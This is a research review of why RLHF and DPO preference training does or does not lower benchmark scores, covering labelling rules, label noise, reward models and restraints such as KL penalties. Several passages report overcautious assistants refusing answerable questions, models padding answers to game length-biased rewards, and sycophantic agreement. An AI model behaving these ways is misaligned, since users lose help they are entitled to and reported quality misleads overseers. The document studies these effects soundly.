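The scored and fixed-winner pairs differ only in which answer is marked as the winner. ArmoRM scored Gemma's answer higher in about 70% of the pairs, so the fixed rule, which always picks Gemma's answer, reversed the winner in roughly 30%. This could make the trained model worse because some of the reversed pairs taught it to prefer the worse answer, and because every pair rewarded whatever made Gemma's writing recognisable.

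Huang and Goyal found evidence of the second effect in the chat answers. Gemma used more emojis, bold text and bullet points than Mistral, and the trained model also used more of them. Training on pairs that differ in style adds nothing to maths ability and may lower the benchmark score, whereas training on pairs that differ in quality on a skill, such as reasoning, should raise it.

DCRM, the measure that gives the paper its name, tries to capture this as a ratio:

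$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

For each pair of answers, $r_\Delta$ is the difference between their reward scores, $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the gap between their log-probabilities under the starting model. A pair scores highly if one answer is much better than the other and they are otherwise similar.

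Datasets with a higher average DCRM gave bigger gains on AlpacaEval (correlation 0.59), but DCRM is less useful for predicting regression. The pairs in which Gemma always beat Llama-3 had an average DCRM of 2.08, almost the same as the 2.07 for a set of Mistral pairs reselected for high DCRM. GSM8K accuracy still ended at 19.82% with one dataset and 22.14% with the other.

Always choosing the same model's answer as the winner isn't always harmful. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that even weak answers can be good training data if one is better than the other, and tests this with 21 datasets built from 100,000 prompts. A common recipe based on this idea treats a larger model's answer as the winner over a smaller model's. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on answers from five such pairs of models. Its GSM8K score started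 at 53.37% and changed by between −0.8 and +0.9 points. In the same comparison, an existing preference mixture made for a 1B OLMo model raised the score by 3.6 points.

The larger and smaller models in those pairs belonged to the same family, such as Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, and probably wrote in a similar style. Gemma and Mistral come from different families and probably wrote less alike. This might explain why one fixed rule barely changed GSM8K accuracy and the other lowered it, though the starting models were different too. A benchmark score can also stay level because the model learned very little, which may have happened in the near-zero results.

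For maths, the useful difference between two answers may be in the reasoning rather than in whether the final answer is correct. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports that correctness of the final answer doesn't explain why such pairs improve reasoning. In its experiments, DPO on the full dataset of 16,500 pairs gave 60% accuracy on hard maths problems, and DPO on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gap in a given aspect of reasoning quality came within 0.65 points of that. Lambert says that in preference data generally, the preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative, and a model can learn from a pair in which both are wrong.

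Kim and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about regression, and they used human preference data. One of their measures is the reference margin, which compares how likely the starting model finds each answer, per token:

$$\Delta p_{\mathrm{ref}} = \frac{\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

A large positive margin means the model already favours the preferred answer, so more training on the pair changes the weights but teaches the model little. When the margin is large and negative, the model strongly favours the rejected answer, and training has to reverse that preference. The team sorted the pairs into four groups by this margin, and separately into four groups by the difference in length between the two answers.

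| Group | Loss, grouped by reference margin | Loss, grouped by length difference |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Second | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Third | 0.52 | 1.77 |
| Highest risk | 0.84 | 1.35 |

The losses are measured in points on an average of general benchmarks. They rise steadily with the margin and less steadily with the length difference. The groups with the smallest and largest margins both improved by 3.33 points on held-out preferences, so the larger loss came with no extra improvement. All of these losses are small. A single test could have fallen more than the average, but these results don't suggest that removing long or one-sided pairs would have prevented a collapse like Mistral's on GSM8K.

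### Mixtures that train benchmark skills directly

Recent preference mixtures often include maths, code and instructions whose answers a program can check. Lambert describes how developers build preference pairs for these tasks. For a maths problem, they label a correct answer as preferred and an incorrect one as rejected. For instruction following, a developer can ask a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", then ask again without that rule. The first poem becomes the preferred answer to the full request, and the second becomes the rejected answer.

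These pairs reward almost the same things the benchmarks measure. GSM8K checks for the right number, and IFEval checks rules much like the one about the letter "g". A gain from these pairs can therefore cancel a loss caused by the rest of the data. If the chat pairs in a mixture would lower a maths score by four points and the maths pairs would raise it by six, the developer sees a two-point gain and reports no regression. That is accurate for the finished model, but it reveals little about the effect of the chat preferences.

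Developers may also adjust the data until the scores look good. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that performance peaked at different amounts of preference data for different kinds of task. The team trained with several dataset sizes and learning rates and kept the combination that did best on its development tests. They also mixed pairs judged by a GPT model with pairs built by the delta-learning recipe, because the two kinds improved different skills. The chosen model is therefore one of those that regressed least, and another amount of the same data might have lowered some scores.

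Djuhera and colleagues similarly revised UltraMix, a selection from their five datasets. The first version had about 170,000 pairs and did worse than TuluDPO on coding and IFEval, so they added maths, code and instruction-following examples. The final version has about 190,000 pairs, roughly a fifth of them maths, and raised all 14 scores for both Llama and Qwen.

The versions seem to differ in more than the added examples, so those examples may not explain the results on their own. UltraFeedback supplied 15% of the first version (about 25,500 pairs) and 4.4% of the last (about 8,400), so the team must have removed or replaced many pairs as well as adding some.

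The maths pairs in these mixtures probably didn't hide a real loss in Djuhera's two models. UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 were both less than 4% maths, yet neither lowered GSM8K or MATH scores in either model. Mistral would be a better test, since UltraFeedback cut its GSM8K score by 10 points in Gao's runs. Retraining Mistral on UltraFeedback with added maths pairs would show how much of that drop the pairs can hide.

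### How far the results apply to human feedback

Most of this evidence comes from AI judgments. GPT-4 judged the responses in UltraFeedback, ArmoRM chose the winners in most of Huang and Goyal's datasets, and Olmo 3 relied on a GPT model and a fixed rule. Human judgments are much scarcer in public data. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The largest recent public collections of human judgments are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets.

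The results from those datasets are reassuring but limited. HelpSteer2 changed Llama's scores by between −1.2 and +2.8 points, but it is the smallest of the five datasets. Djuhera and colleagues also trained both models on part of the newer HelpSteer3, using different training settings. Compared with the SFT checkpoints, Llama's averages on two groups of six benchmarks rose by 0.6 and 2.1 points, and Qwen's rose by 1.0 and 1.7. They published only these averages, so scores on individual benchmarks could have fallen.

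The findings about prompts should carry over best, because a dataset without maths gives a model no maths practice, whoever judges the answers. For example, Bai's team at Anthropic collected human feedback on conversations with hardly any code, so the topics covered give no reason to expect the modest HumanEval gain they saw. The findings about differences between answers depend more on the judge. People might notice errors that ArmoRM misses, or be more easily swayed by length and formatting.

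All of these experiments used DPO, whereas with PPO the preference pairs affect the model only through the reward model. A fixed difference in style could still do harm if the reward model learns to reward it, but the size of the effect might be quite different. Gao and colleagues say they designed and tested their principle about difficult examples only for DPO, which limits how directly it applies to RLHF with a separate reward model.

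### What to look for in a dataset description

A useful description of the preference data gives the number of examples for each skill, the models or people that wrote the answers, and the rule for choosing the preferred answer. If a report lists maths and code among its preference data, steady scores on GSM8K and HumanEval are weak evidence that preference training is harmless in general. Scores on skills outside the mixture are more informative. WinoGrande tested such a skill in Djuhera's runs, and for a chat-only dataset, translation or reading comprehension could do so, since InstructGPT lost the most there.

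The strongest check is to train again from the same checkpoint, replacing the benchmark-like pairs with other pairs so that the amount of training stays the same. If the maths score then falls below its starting level, the benchmark-like pairs were offsetting a loss in the original run. If it stays level, the chat preferences probably weren't harming that skill.

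## Check what the labellers and reward model favoured

The choice of which answer wins each pair can change the trained model. In Huang and Goyal's runs with the same Gemma and Mistral answers, GSM8K accuracy fell further when Gemma's answer always won than when a reward model picked each winner. So one possible reason for "no regression" is that the labellers or reward model happened to favour the kind of answer that scores well on benchmarks.

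### How a judgment affects a benchmark score

Suppose a user asks for 15% of 80, and a labeller compares the bare answer "12" with a friendly, well-organised explanation that arrives at 14. If the labeller checks the sum, they will prefer "12", and training on many such choices should maintain or raise the model's maths score. Otherwise, they may prefer the explanation for its tone and length. Training on those choices makes friendly explanations more likely whether or not they are right, so the maths score can fall.

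The reward model can also learn to favour something the labellers didn't intend, even when they are careful. If the correct answers in a dataset tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to score answers by their length, which is much easier to detect than correct arithmetic. The language model can then earn more reward by padding its answers.

The choice of labellers probably matters too. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (Kim and Seo, 2024) cites earlier research in which crowdworkers often judged answers by surface qualities such as conciseness, while experts paid more attention to whether the answers were factual and complete.

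There is some evidence that rewarding correctness helps. In the LLaVA experiments, the 7B model lost less on MMBench with a fact-augmented reward than with a plain one. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) applies a similar idea to text by adding correctness checks to the score used to choose answers for DPO pairs.

Labels can also reward the wrong format. *RE-PO* (2025) gives an example from a dataset based on UltraFeedback, where the prompt asked for only a whole number from 1 to 14. The preferred answer began with the correct number, 13, but then posed and answered a series of other problems, often wrongly. A model that learns to do this could lose marks on a test that expects a bare answer, even if it gives the correct answer first.

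### What Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded

Bai and colleagues mostly let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant. They told the workers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only answers that were both honest and helpful. But they didn't expect the workers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work.

The researchers selected workers for the quality of their writing and conversations, and didn't filter them by how well their choices matched anyone else's. When the researchers later judged about 320 of the same pairs, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

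The reward model could favour confident errors. In one test pair about how US presidential elections work, it strongly preferred a fluent answer that gave the wrong number of electors over a better answer that admitted to not knowing and suggested a Google search. This may not be typical, because researchers wrote both answers by hand and the reward model had trained only on answers written by models. It picked the better answer in 86% of the pairs in that test set.

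Many benchmarks wouldn't detect this weakness. On TriviaQA, for example, "I don't know" scores no higher than a wrong answer, so a model that learns to guess confidently may gain a few points. Its score can therefore hold steady even if the model has become less honest about what it doesn't know.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels conflicted. Bai's team trained reward models on sets of 42,000 comparisons, varying the share about harmlessness from 0% to 100%. Reward models trained on only one kind of comparison scored far below chance on the other, meaning they usually picked the wrong answer. This makes sense because a refusal is often the safest reply to a harmful request and the least useful reply to an ordinary one.

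Larger reward models were less sensitive to the proportions, and to the weights in the experiment described earlier. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at separating harmful requests from reasonable ones, which would let them apply a different standard to each.

Because the balance was wrong, many early versions of the assistant gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The workers who tried to provoke bad behaviour had always picked the more harmful answer, so the model learned from their data what to avoid but not how to reply well. The team partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning.

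An overcautious model can lose benchmark points by refusing questions it could answer. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports that safety training suppresses cultural knowledge in this way. It also shows that refusals are hard to count, because the study used a language model to identify them and a later check of about 219,000 responses labelled as refusals, from 26 models, found that 36.5% probably contained a real answer. The suppression effect remained after the researchers corrected the labels.

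Some pairs of goals don't conflict like this. When Bai's team added judgments about the quality of summaries, large reward models did equally well on summaries and on the original data. All these results measure how well reward models predict human choices. The benchmark scores in the same paper come from assistants trained on both kinds of feedback, so they don't show whether a different balance between them would have caused a regression.

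### A reward with different rules for open and closed questions

Kim and Seo tested rewards more directly. They replaced the learned reward model with a formula made of simple features:

$$R = \begin{cases} \text{length} \times \text{variety} \times \text{relevance to the question} & \text{for open-ended questions} \\ \text{variety} \times \text{similarity to a reference answer} & \text{for closed questions} \end{cases}$$

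Length is the number of words divided by 100. Variety is the share of three-word sequences that are distinct, so repetition lowers it. A text-retrieval model measures relevance and similarity. GPT-4 sorted the questions into open-ended ones, such as "How can I make a good first impression?", and closed ones, such as "How many movies are in the Fast and Furious franchise?"

They ran PPO from one SFT model with several rewards, including two existing reward models, UltraRM-13B and StarlingRM-34B. They then measured each trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval and its score on Super-NaturalInstructions (SuperNI), a collection of language tasks with written instructions. The SuperNI score measures word overlap with a reference answer.

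| Reward used in PPO | AlpacaEval win rate | SuperNI |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 23.2% | 34.9 |
| UltraRM-13B | 34.1% | 28.8 |
| StarlingRM-34B | 44.0% | 17.3 |
| Length only | 24.1% | 7.4 |
| Length × variety | 41.6% | 13.1 |
| Length × variety × relevance | 41.5% | 22.6 |
| Different rules by question type | 37.2% | 34.9 |
| Same rules, question types assigned at random | 34.8% | 28.4 |

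StarlingRM-34B gave the highest AlpacaEval win rate but halved the SuperNI score. The reward that treated the two question types differently gave a smaller gain on AlpacaEval and left SuperNI unchanged. Starting from the same model, a developer could report no regression with that reward but would see a large one with StarlingRM-34B.

The last row is the most informative because it uses the same features as the row above. Applying the wrong rule to some questions lowered the SuperNI score by 6.5 points. Rewarding length on every question probably hurts performance because many SuperNI tasks need a short, specific answer.

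This comparison reflects more than human preferences. For closed questions, the formula uses a reference answer, which the learned reward models don't receive. StarlingRM was trained on AI feedback. Because SuperNI measures word overlap, some of the loss in score may reflect wordier answers rather than lost ability.

Choosing a more accurate reward model wouldn't necessarily have prevented the loss. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, StarlingRM scored 85.1%, UltraRM 70.6% and the question-type formula 59.5%. Their order on SuperNI was exactly the reverse. (Length alone scored only 52.2% on RewardBench and did the most damage of all, so low accuracy is no protection either.)

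Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) also found in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models trained better language models than the most accurate ones did. Their evidence is weaker here because they used small T5 models and scored the results with other reward models instead of benchmarks.

### One dataset and five measures of trustworthiness

Training on a single set of human judgments can improve one score and lower another. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) trained three Pythia models and Llama-7B on about 100,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They ran SFT on the preferred replies, then either PPO or DPO, and compared the trained models with the originals.

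| Measure | Average change | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | 31% better | SFT, then PPO or DPO |
| Toxicity | About the same | Small rise with SFT, then a fall |
| Agreement with stereotypes | 150% higher | SFT |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | 25% lower | SFT |
| Leaks of private information | 12% higher | PPO or DPO |

The ethics figure is a relative change. The test describes 983 morally wrong actions, and the score is the share the model fails to recognise as wrong. That share fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and to 40.3% with DPO.

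Li and colleagues see ethics as the measure closest to what the preference data reward. But the models' ethics scores may have improved because the models became more inclined to say "yes". The ethics test asks whether an action is against human morality, and "yes" is always correct. The stereotype test asks whether the model agrees with a biased statement, and "yes" always counts as bias. A model more inclined to say "yes" would therefore do better on ethics and worse on stereotypes, which is what happened. The team also suggests that training on helpfulness made the models more likely to agree with users. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test would show whether moral judgment improved.

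The data suggest a simpler explanation for the toxicity result. An automatic detector rated 5.7% of the preferred replies as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. SFT trains the model to copy the preferred replies, including the toxic ones, while PPO and DPO also use the contrast with the rejected replies.

The TruthfulQA result is harder to attribute to the labels. Anthropic's own large models improved on it after training on judgments from the same collection, and Bai and colleagues thought their instructions about honesty were the likely reason. Li's team used models of at most 7 billion parameters and began with SFT, which caused most of the decline. Similar labels therefore led to opposite results in different pipelines. Li's study used only one preference dataset, so it can't show how other labels would have affected the result.

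### Human and AI labels compared

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, kept the rest of the training the same and changed who judged the answers. They trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, then used each to train a much smaller version of PaLM 2. People rated the results:

| Outcome | Human labels | AI labels |
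|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate over SFT model | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate over SFT model | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of replies rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

The differences in win rate weren't statistically significant. The AI-labelled model was noticeably more harmless than the human-labelled one, and both beat the SFT model's 64% harmless rate. These results measure what people liked, so they don't show whether the two models would score the same on maths or factual knowledge. If the AI-labelled model was more harmless because it refused more often, it could do worse on a knowledge test.

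*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on openly documented post-training methods, gives benchmark scores, but only for AI judges. Five language models labelled the same answers to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the team ran DPO on each set of labels. The average over 12 tests ranged from 56.6 to 57.3, and scores on any single test differed by at most 2.9 points. When the judges are all strong language models, the choice between them seems to matter little. But these models may share many preferences, and hurried crowdworkers could disagree with the models much more than the models disagree with one another.

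Another comparison of AI judges gave a similar result on a chat test. In *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), DPO with labels from each of three models raised Qwen2.5-7B's Arena-Hard score from 18.3 to between 51.9 and 55.4, with overlapping margins of error.

People differ in what they reward. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al., 2025) analysed seven preference datasets and found that Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while Anthropic's crowdworkers disliked them. Users of LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. Relabelling the harmful examples in the LMArena data improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance.

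The most careful experiment with human raters, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), measured other outcomes. Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate answers from one shared set, then ran DPO on seven models with different groups' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, but did not differ significantly in emotional awareness.

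The team's method of combining ratings had larger effects. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, majority voting by 0.158, and keeping only unanimous ratings by 0.039. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers, so the unanimous set was much smaller, which may explain why it reduced toxicity least. None of these outcomes measures knowledge or reasoning.

### Random mistakes in the labels

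Some disagreement is just error, and random errors should affect a model differently from a consistent taste for long answers. Suppose mistakes swap the winner in a random share $\eta$ of pairs. At the start of DPO, a swapped pair pushes the weights in exactly the opposite direction, so the average update becomes:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,(1-2\eta)\,\mathbb{E}[g_w-g_l]$$

With 30% of labels swapped, the average update towards better answers and away from worse ones has only 40% of its original strength. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's public dataset are wrong. If those errors were random, only 22% of the strength would remain.

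A model trained on very noisy labels might therefore show no regression because it learned very little. This is only a rough guide, since updates still move the weights even when they mostly cancel. Real mistakes also aren't evenly spread. According to the same paper, complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that a typical annotator is often inconsistent even across similar prompts.

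Reward models tolerate moderate random label noise quite well. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), randomising 25% of the labels lowered average accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 80.4%. Randomising all of them lowered it to 53.2%, close to the 50% expected by chance. A consistent bias could do more harm because its effects add up instead of cancelling. Huang and Goyal's fixed rule had such a bias because every label it reversed favoured Gemma's writing style.

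Few studies change human labels or labellers' instructions while keeping the prompts and answers fixed, and report accuracy on standard benchmarks. *Users as Annotators* (2025) includes MMLU and GSM8K among its tests, but its 400 annotators are simulated. *PLC-DPO* (2026) swaps the winners in 0% to 30% of UltraFeedback pairs and gives every training method the same corrupted data. Comparing MMLU and GSM8K scores across those noise levels would help, as would repeating the experiment with labellers told to check facts. For now, the evidence that differences in human judgment explain why some models regress and others don't is mostly indirect.

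### What a report should disclose about its judgments

A report of "no regression" should identify who judged the answers and include the instructions they received. The most useful details are whether labellers had to check facts, how they were told to treat refusals and long answers, and what happened when they had no clear preference. Anthropic, for example, dropped comparisons in which the labeller had only the weakest preference.

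The report should also include how often labellers agreed. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), a review of major RLHF papers found that most omitted this from their methods sections. The rate needs some explanation, since people may disagree because of carelessness, unclear instructions or different values. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* points out that each cause needs a different remedy. Publishing each person's labels, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends, would let other researchers investigate the disagreement.

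The developer should name the reward model's training data and report the reward model's accuracy separately for chat, maths and factual questions. To test for shortcuts, the developer can give it pairs in which a short answer is right and a long, polished one is wrong, then count how often it prefers the wrong answer. The developer should also compare the length of the language model's benchmark answers and its refusal rate before and after RLHF. If the score fell while answers grew longer or refusals became more common, rescoring the answers by hand would show how many points the model lost on questions it could still answer.

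## Check how far training moved the model

A model may learn too little to regress because its labels are noisy, or because the developer trains it only briefly or keeps it close to its starting point. A model that ends up almost identical to its SFT checkpoint will have almost the same benchmark scores, whatever the preference data contain.

### How developers hold a model back

Developers have several ways to limit what RLHF changes, and they often combine them:

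- **KL penalty:** with $\beta=0.02$, an answer that has become 100 times likelier loses about 0.09 of its reward, so the change has to earn at least that much.
- **Early stopping:** the developer keeps a checkpoint from partway through training, after fewer updates.
- **Low learning rate:** each update changes the weights less.
- **Frozen layers:** part of the network stays exactly as it was, as in trlX's PPO runs.
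- **Low-rank updates (LoRA):** the original weight matrix stays fixed, and training adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 16, that means about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.
- **Pretraining text:** extra updates reward the model for predicting ordinary text, which opposes changes that would make it worse at this.
- **Weight averaging:** after training, the developer moves the weights part of the way back.

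Freezing layers or using LoRA limits which weight changes are possible, but doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour, because the trainable weights can still change a lot.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compares several restraints, though in supervised training on 5,000 synthetic news passages and not in RLHF. These are its scores, in per cent, for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct:

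| Training | New facts | IFEval | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| With a KL penalty | 40.1 | 69.8 | 27.6 | 75.0 |
| With LoRA | 35.6 | 75.9 | 43.5 | 78.7 |
| Learning rate chosen to limit forgetting | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |

The models in the last two rows kept most of their maths score but learned fewer new facts. Choosing a better learning rate worked slightly better than LoRA on all four measures. The KL penalty barely improved the maths score here, although it recovered most of the lost maths score in a 3B model from the same family.

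A KL penalty can also be too weak to have much effect. In PPO experiments on 150-million-parameter models, *Echo Chamber* (2025) found that a KL coefficient of 0.001 gave much the same performance as no penalty. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes PPO with a coefficient of 0.04 and reports that, with its reward model, this penalty was enough to counteract the alignment tax on common sense and reading comprehension, but it doesn't extend that claim to code or maths.

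### InstructGPT with pretraining text

OpenAI also used a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.02, and its models still lost a lot of reading comprehension. Ouyang's team then added the pretraining term to the usual objective of reward minus KL penalty:

$$J_{\text{PPO-ptx}}=J_{\text{PPO}}+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pre}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

$J_{\text{PPO}}$ is the usual objective, and $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is the text used to pretrain GPT-3. The version with pretraining text, called PPO-ptx, has $\gamma=27.8$ and draws eight pretraining examples for every answer the model writes during reinforcement learning. These are the 175B scores:

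| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | Zero-shot | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | Few-shot | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | Zero-shot | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP (F1) | Few-shot | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | Zero-shot | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | Few-shot | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French–English translation (BLEU) | Zero-shot | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
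| French–English translation (BLEU) | Few-shot | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

With solved examples in the prompt, PPO-ptx recovered the whole SQuADv2 loss and about three-quarters of the losses on DROP and translation. Without examples, it was still more than 4 points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and translation, and 12 points below on DROP. The paper's abstract calls the regressions "minimal", which is fair for the few-shot scores but not for zero-shot DROP. Labellers liked the PPO-ptx models about as much as the plain PPO ones.

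A stronger KL penalty didn't work as well. Ouyang's team raised the coefficient to 2.0, a hundred times the default, and the model still hadn't fully recovered on DROP and SQuADv2, while its reward fell sharply. The results were similar when the team penalized distance from GPT-3 instead of the SFT checkpoint, which suggests that the abilities the SFT checkpoint had already lost don't fully explain the problem. Pretraining text may work better because it counters particular harmful changes, rather than discouraging all changes to the answers as the penalty does.

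The amount of training mattered even when pretraining text was mixed in. When the team trained the 1.3B model for twice as long as usual, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

### One training run, two possible conclusions

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023, revised 2024), Lin, Lin and colleagues tracked benchmark scores during training. They applied SFT to the open model OpenLLaMA-3B using ShareGPT conversations. For RLHF, they used rejection sampling fine-tuning with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the model trained on those answers. The main run had ten rounds.

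As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Accuracy on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

Suppose two teams do this run with the same starting model, preference data, reward model and algorithm, but one stops near the point when its common-sense score peaks and the other continues to the end. The first can report that RLHF improved common sense, while the second may find that the gain has disappeared or turned into a loss. Both would see the translation score fall, but the first team's loss would be smaller and easier to dismiss as noise.

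As Zhu's team strengthened DPO's changes in its mixing experiment, Llama's GSM8K accuracy also rose and then fell. Perhaps early changes help a model present its answers properly, while damage to other skills builds up more slowly. Neither study tested that explanation.

### Averaging the weights

Lin's team compared ways of reducing these losses and found that simple averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and benchmark scores than nearly all the others. If $\theta_0$ is the weights before RLHF and $\theta$ is the weights afterwards, the averaged model has weights:

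$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

With $\alpha=0.2$, a weight that RLHF moved from 0.50 to 0.60 becomes 0.52. The developer can try many values of $\alpha$ without retraining.

The alternatives included early stopping, LoRA and penalties on weight changes. For PPO, Lin and colleagues also tried KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger penalties reduced forgetting but gave a worse trade-off than averaging. With coefficients below 0.05, the model collapsed before reaching its best reward, so the comparison provides little evidence about very weak penalties.

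Replaying pretraining text beat averaging on reading comprehension but not on common sense or translation. The team replayed up to 1.6 billion tokens, four times the amount of RLHF data. That is a little over 0.1% of OpenLLaMA's pretraining data, so the sample may have contained too little material for some skills.

The paper recommends $\alpha=0.2$, which it says reduces the tax without hurting alignment. This is surprising because $\alpha=0.2$ keeps only a fifth of RLHF's change to the weights. The paper also says the methods it compared, including averaging, lowered the reward as they reduced the tax. A developer should therefore check how this value affects reward before adopting it.

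The published scores for larger models come from a refined version that divides the network into three groups of layers and gives each its own ratio, with an average of 0.2. The team applied it to Zephyr-7B-β, a Mistral model trained with DPO:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Reading (F1) | Common sense | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34% | 36.55 |
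| After layer-wise averaging | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55% | 37.23 |

All four scores rose, though the common sense score hardly changed. Results were similar for a Zephyr model based on Gemma, whose reading score rose from 41.15 to 42.45. The comparison leaves out the scores before DPO, so we can't tell how much of the original loss the averaging recovered. Still, it shows that a developer can raise benchmark scores after RLHF without changing the preference data.

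### Whether KL divergence predicts forgetting

If the amount of change explains regression, a measure of that change should predict it. Shenfeld and colleagues propose such a measure in *RL's Razor*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

$\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the trained model and $\tau$ is the set of prompts for the new task. A developer can calculate this without data from the old tasks.

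Shenfeld's measure is the reverse of the KL divergence in the RLHF penalty, since it averages over answers from the starting model instead of the trained one. If training cuts the probability of an answer from 50% to 0.5%, that answer adds about 2.3 to Shenfeld's measure but almost nothing to the RLHF version, because the trained model rarely writes it.

The team tested many candidate predictors of forgetting on a small network. The network first learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained only on telling odd digits from even ones. The team measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on clothing. A quadratic curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2=0.96$), compared with 93% for KL in the direction used in RLHF. Measures of weight change explained only 34–58%. In experiments with a 3B language model, KL divergence explained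 71%.

Shenfeld's team also offers a reason why reinforcement learning tends to move a model less than SFT. Suppose a model gives wrong answer A half the time, right answer B 30% of the time and right answer C 20% of the time. Removing A and keeping the ratio of B to C gives 60% B and 40% C, with a KL divergence of 0.69 in the RLHF direction. This is the closest model to the original that is always right. SFT on examples that always use C would lead to a divergence of 1.61. The team proves that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward approaches the closest model that is always right.

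This argument is weaker for human preferences. A reward model gives B and C different scores, so without a penalty, the model earns the most reward by always giving the higher-scoring one, even if that moves it further from where it started. This may help explain why OpenAI's PPO models regressed so much on benchmarks despite learning from their own answers.

Shenfeld's team also tested training on fixed pairs. They used SimPO, a method similar to DPO, on science questions with correct and incorrect answers from other sources. SimPO's balance of learning and forgetting resembled that of SFT, and it moved the model further than reinforcement learning did for the same accuracy.

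### Later tests of the prediction

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across their models, methods and tasks. Their results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct show where the prediction works and where it fails:

| Task and training | KL divergence | Average loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, reinforcement learning | 4.1 | 0.3 points |
| MMLU, SFT on a 70B model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 points |
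| MMLU, SFT on its own initial answers | 39.3 | 34.6 points |
| Countdown, reinforcement learning | 70.6 | −0.6 points (a gain) |
| Countdown, SFT on its own initial answers | 796.7 | 25.3 points |

Within each task, the runs with far lower KL divergence forgot far less. But of the two SFT runs on MMLU, the one with higher KL divergence forgot less, and reinforcement learning on Countdown had a higher KL divergence than either of them yet showed no forgetting on average. KL values don't seem comparable across different prompts and answer lengths. The team estimated each value from 100 examples, which adds some noise.

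*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* found even less consistency, with correlations from −0.55 to +0.54 depending on the model, training documents and test. Each correlation came from only six runs, so it would need to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. These results don't support the prediction, but they are too weak to refute it.

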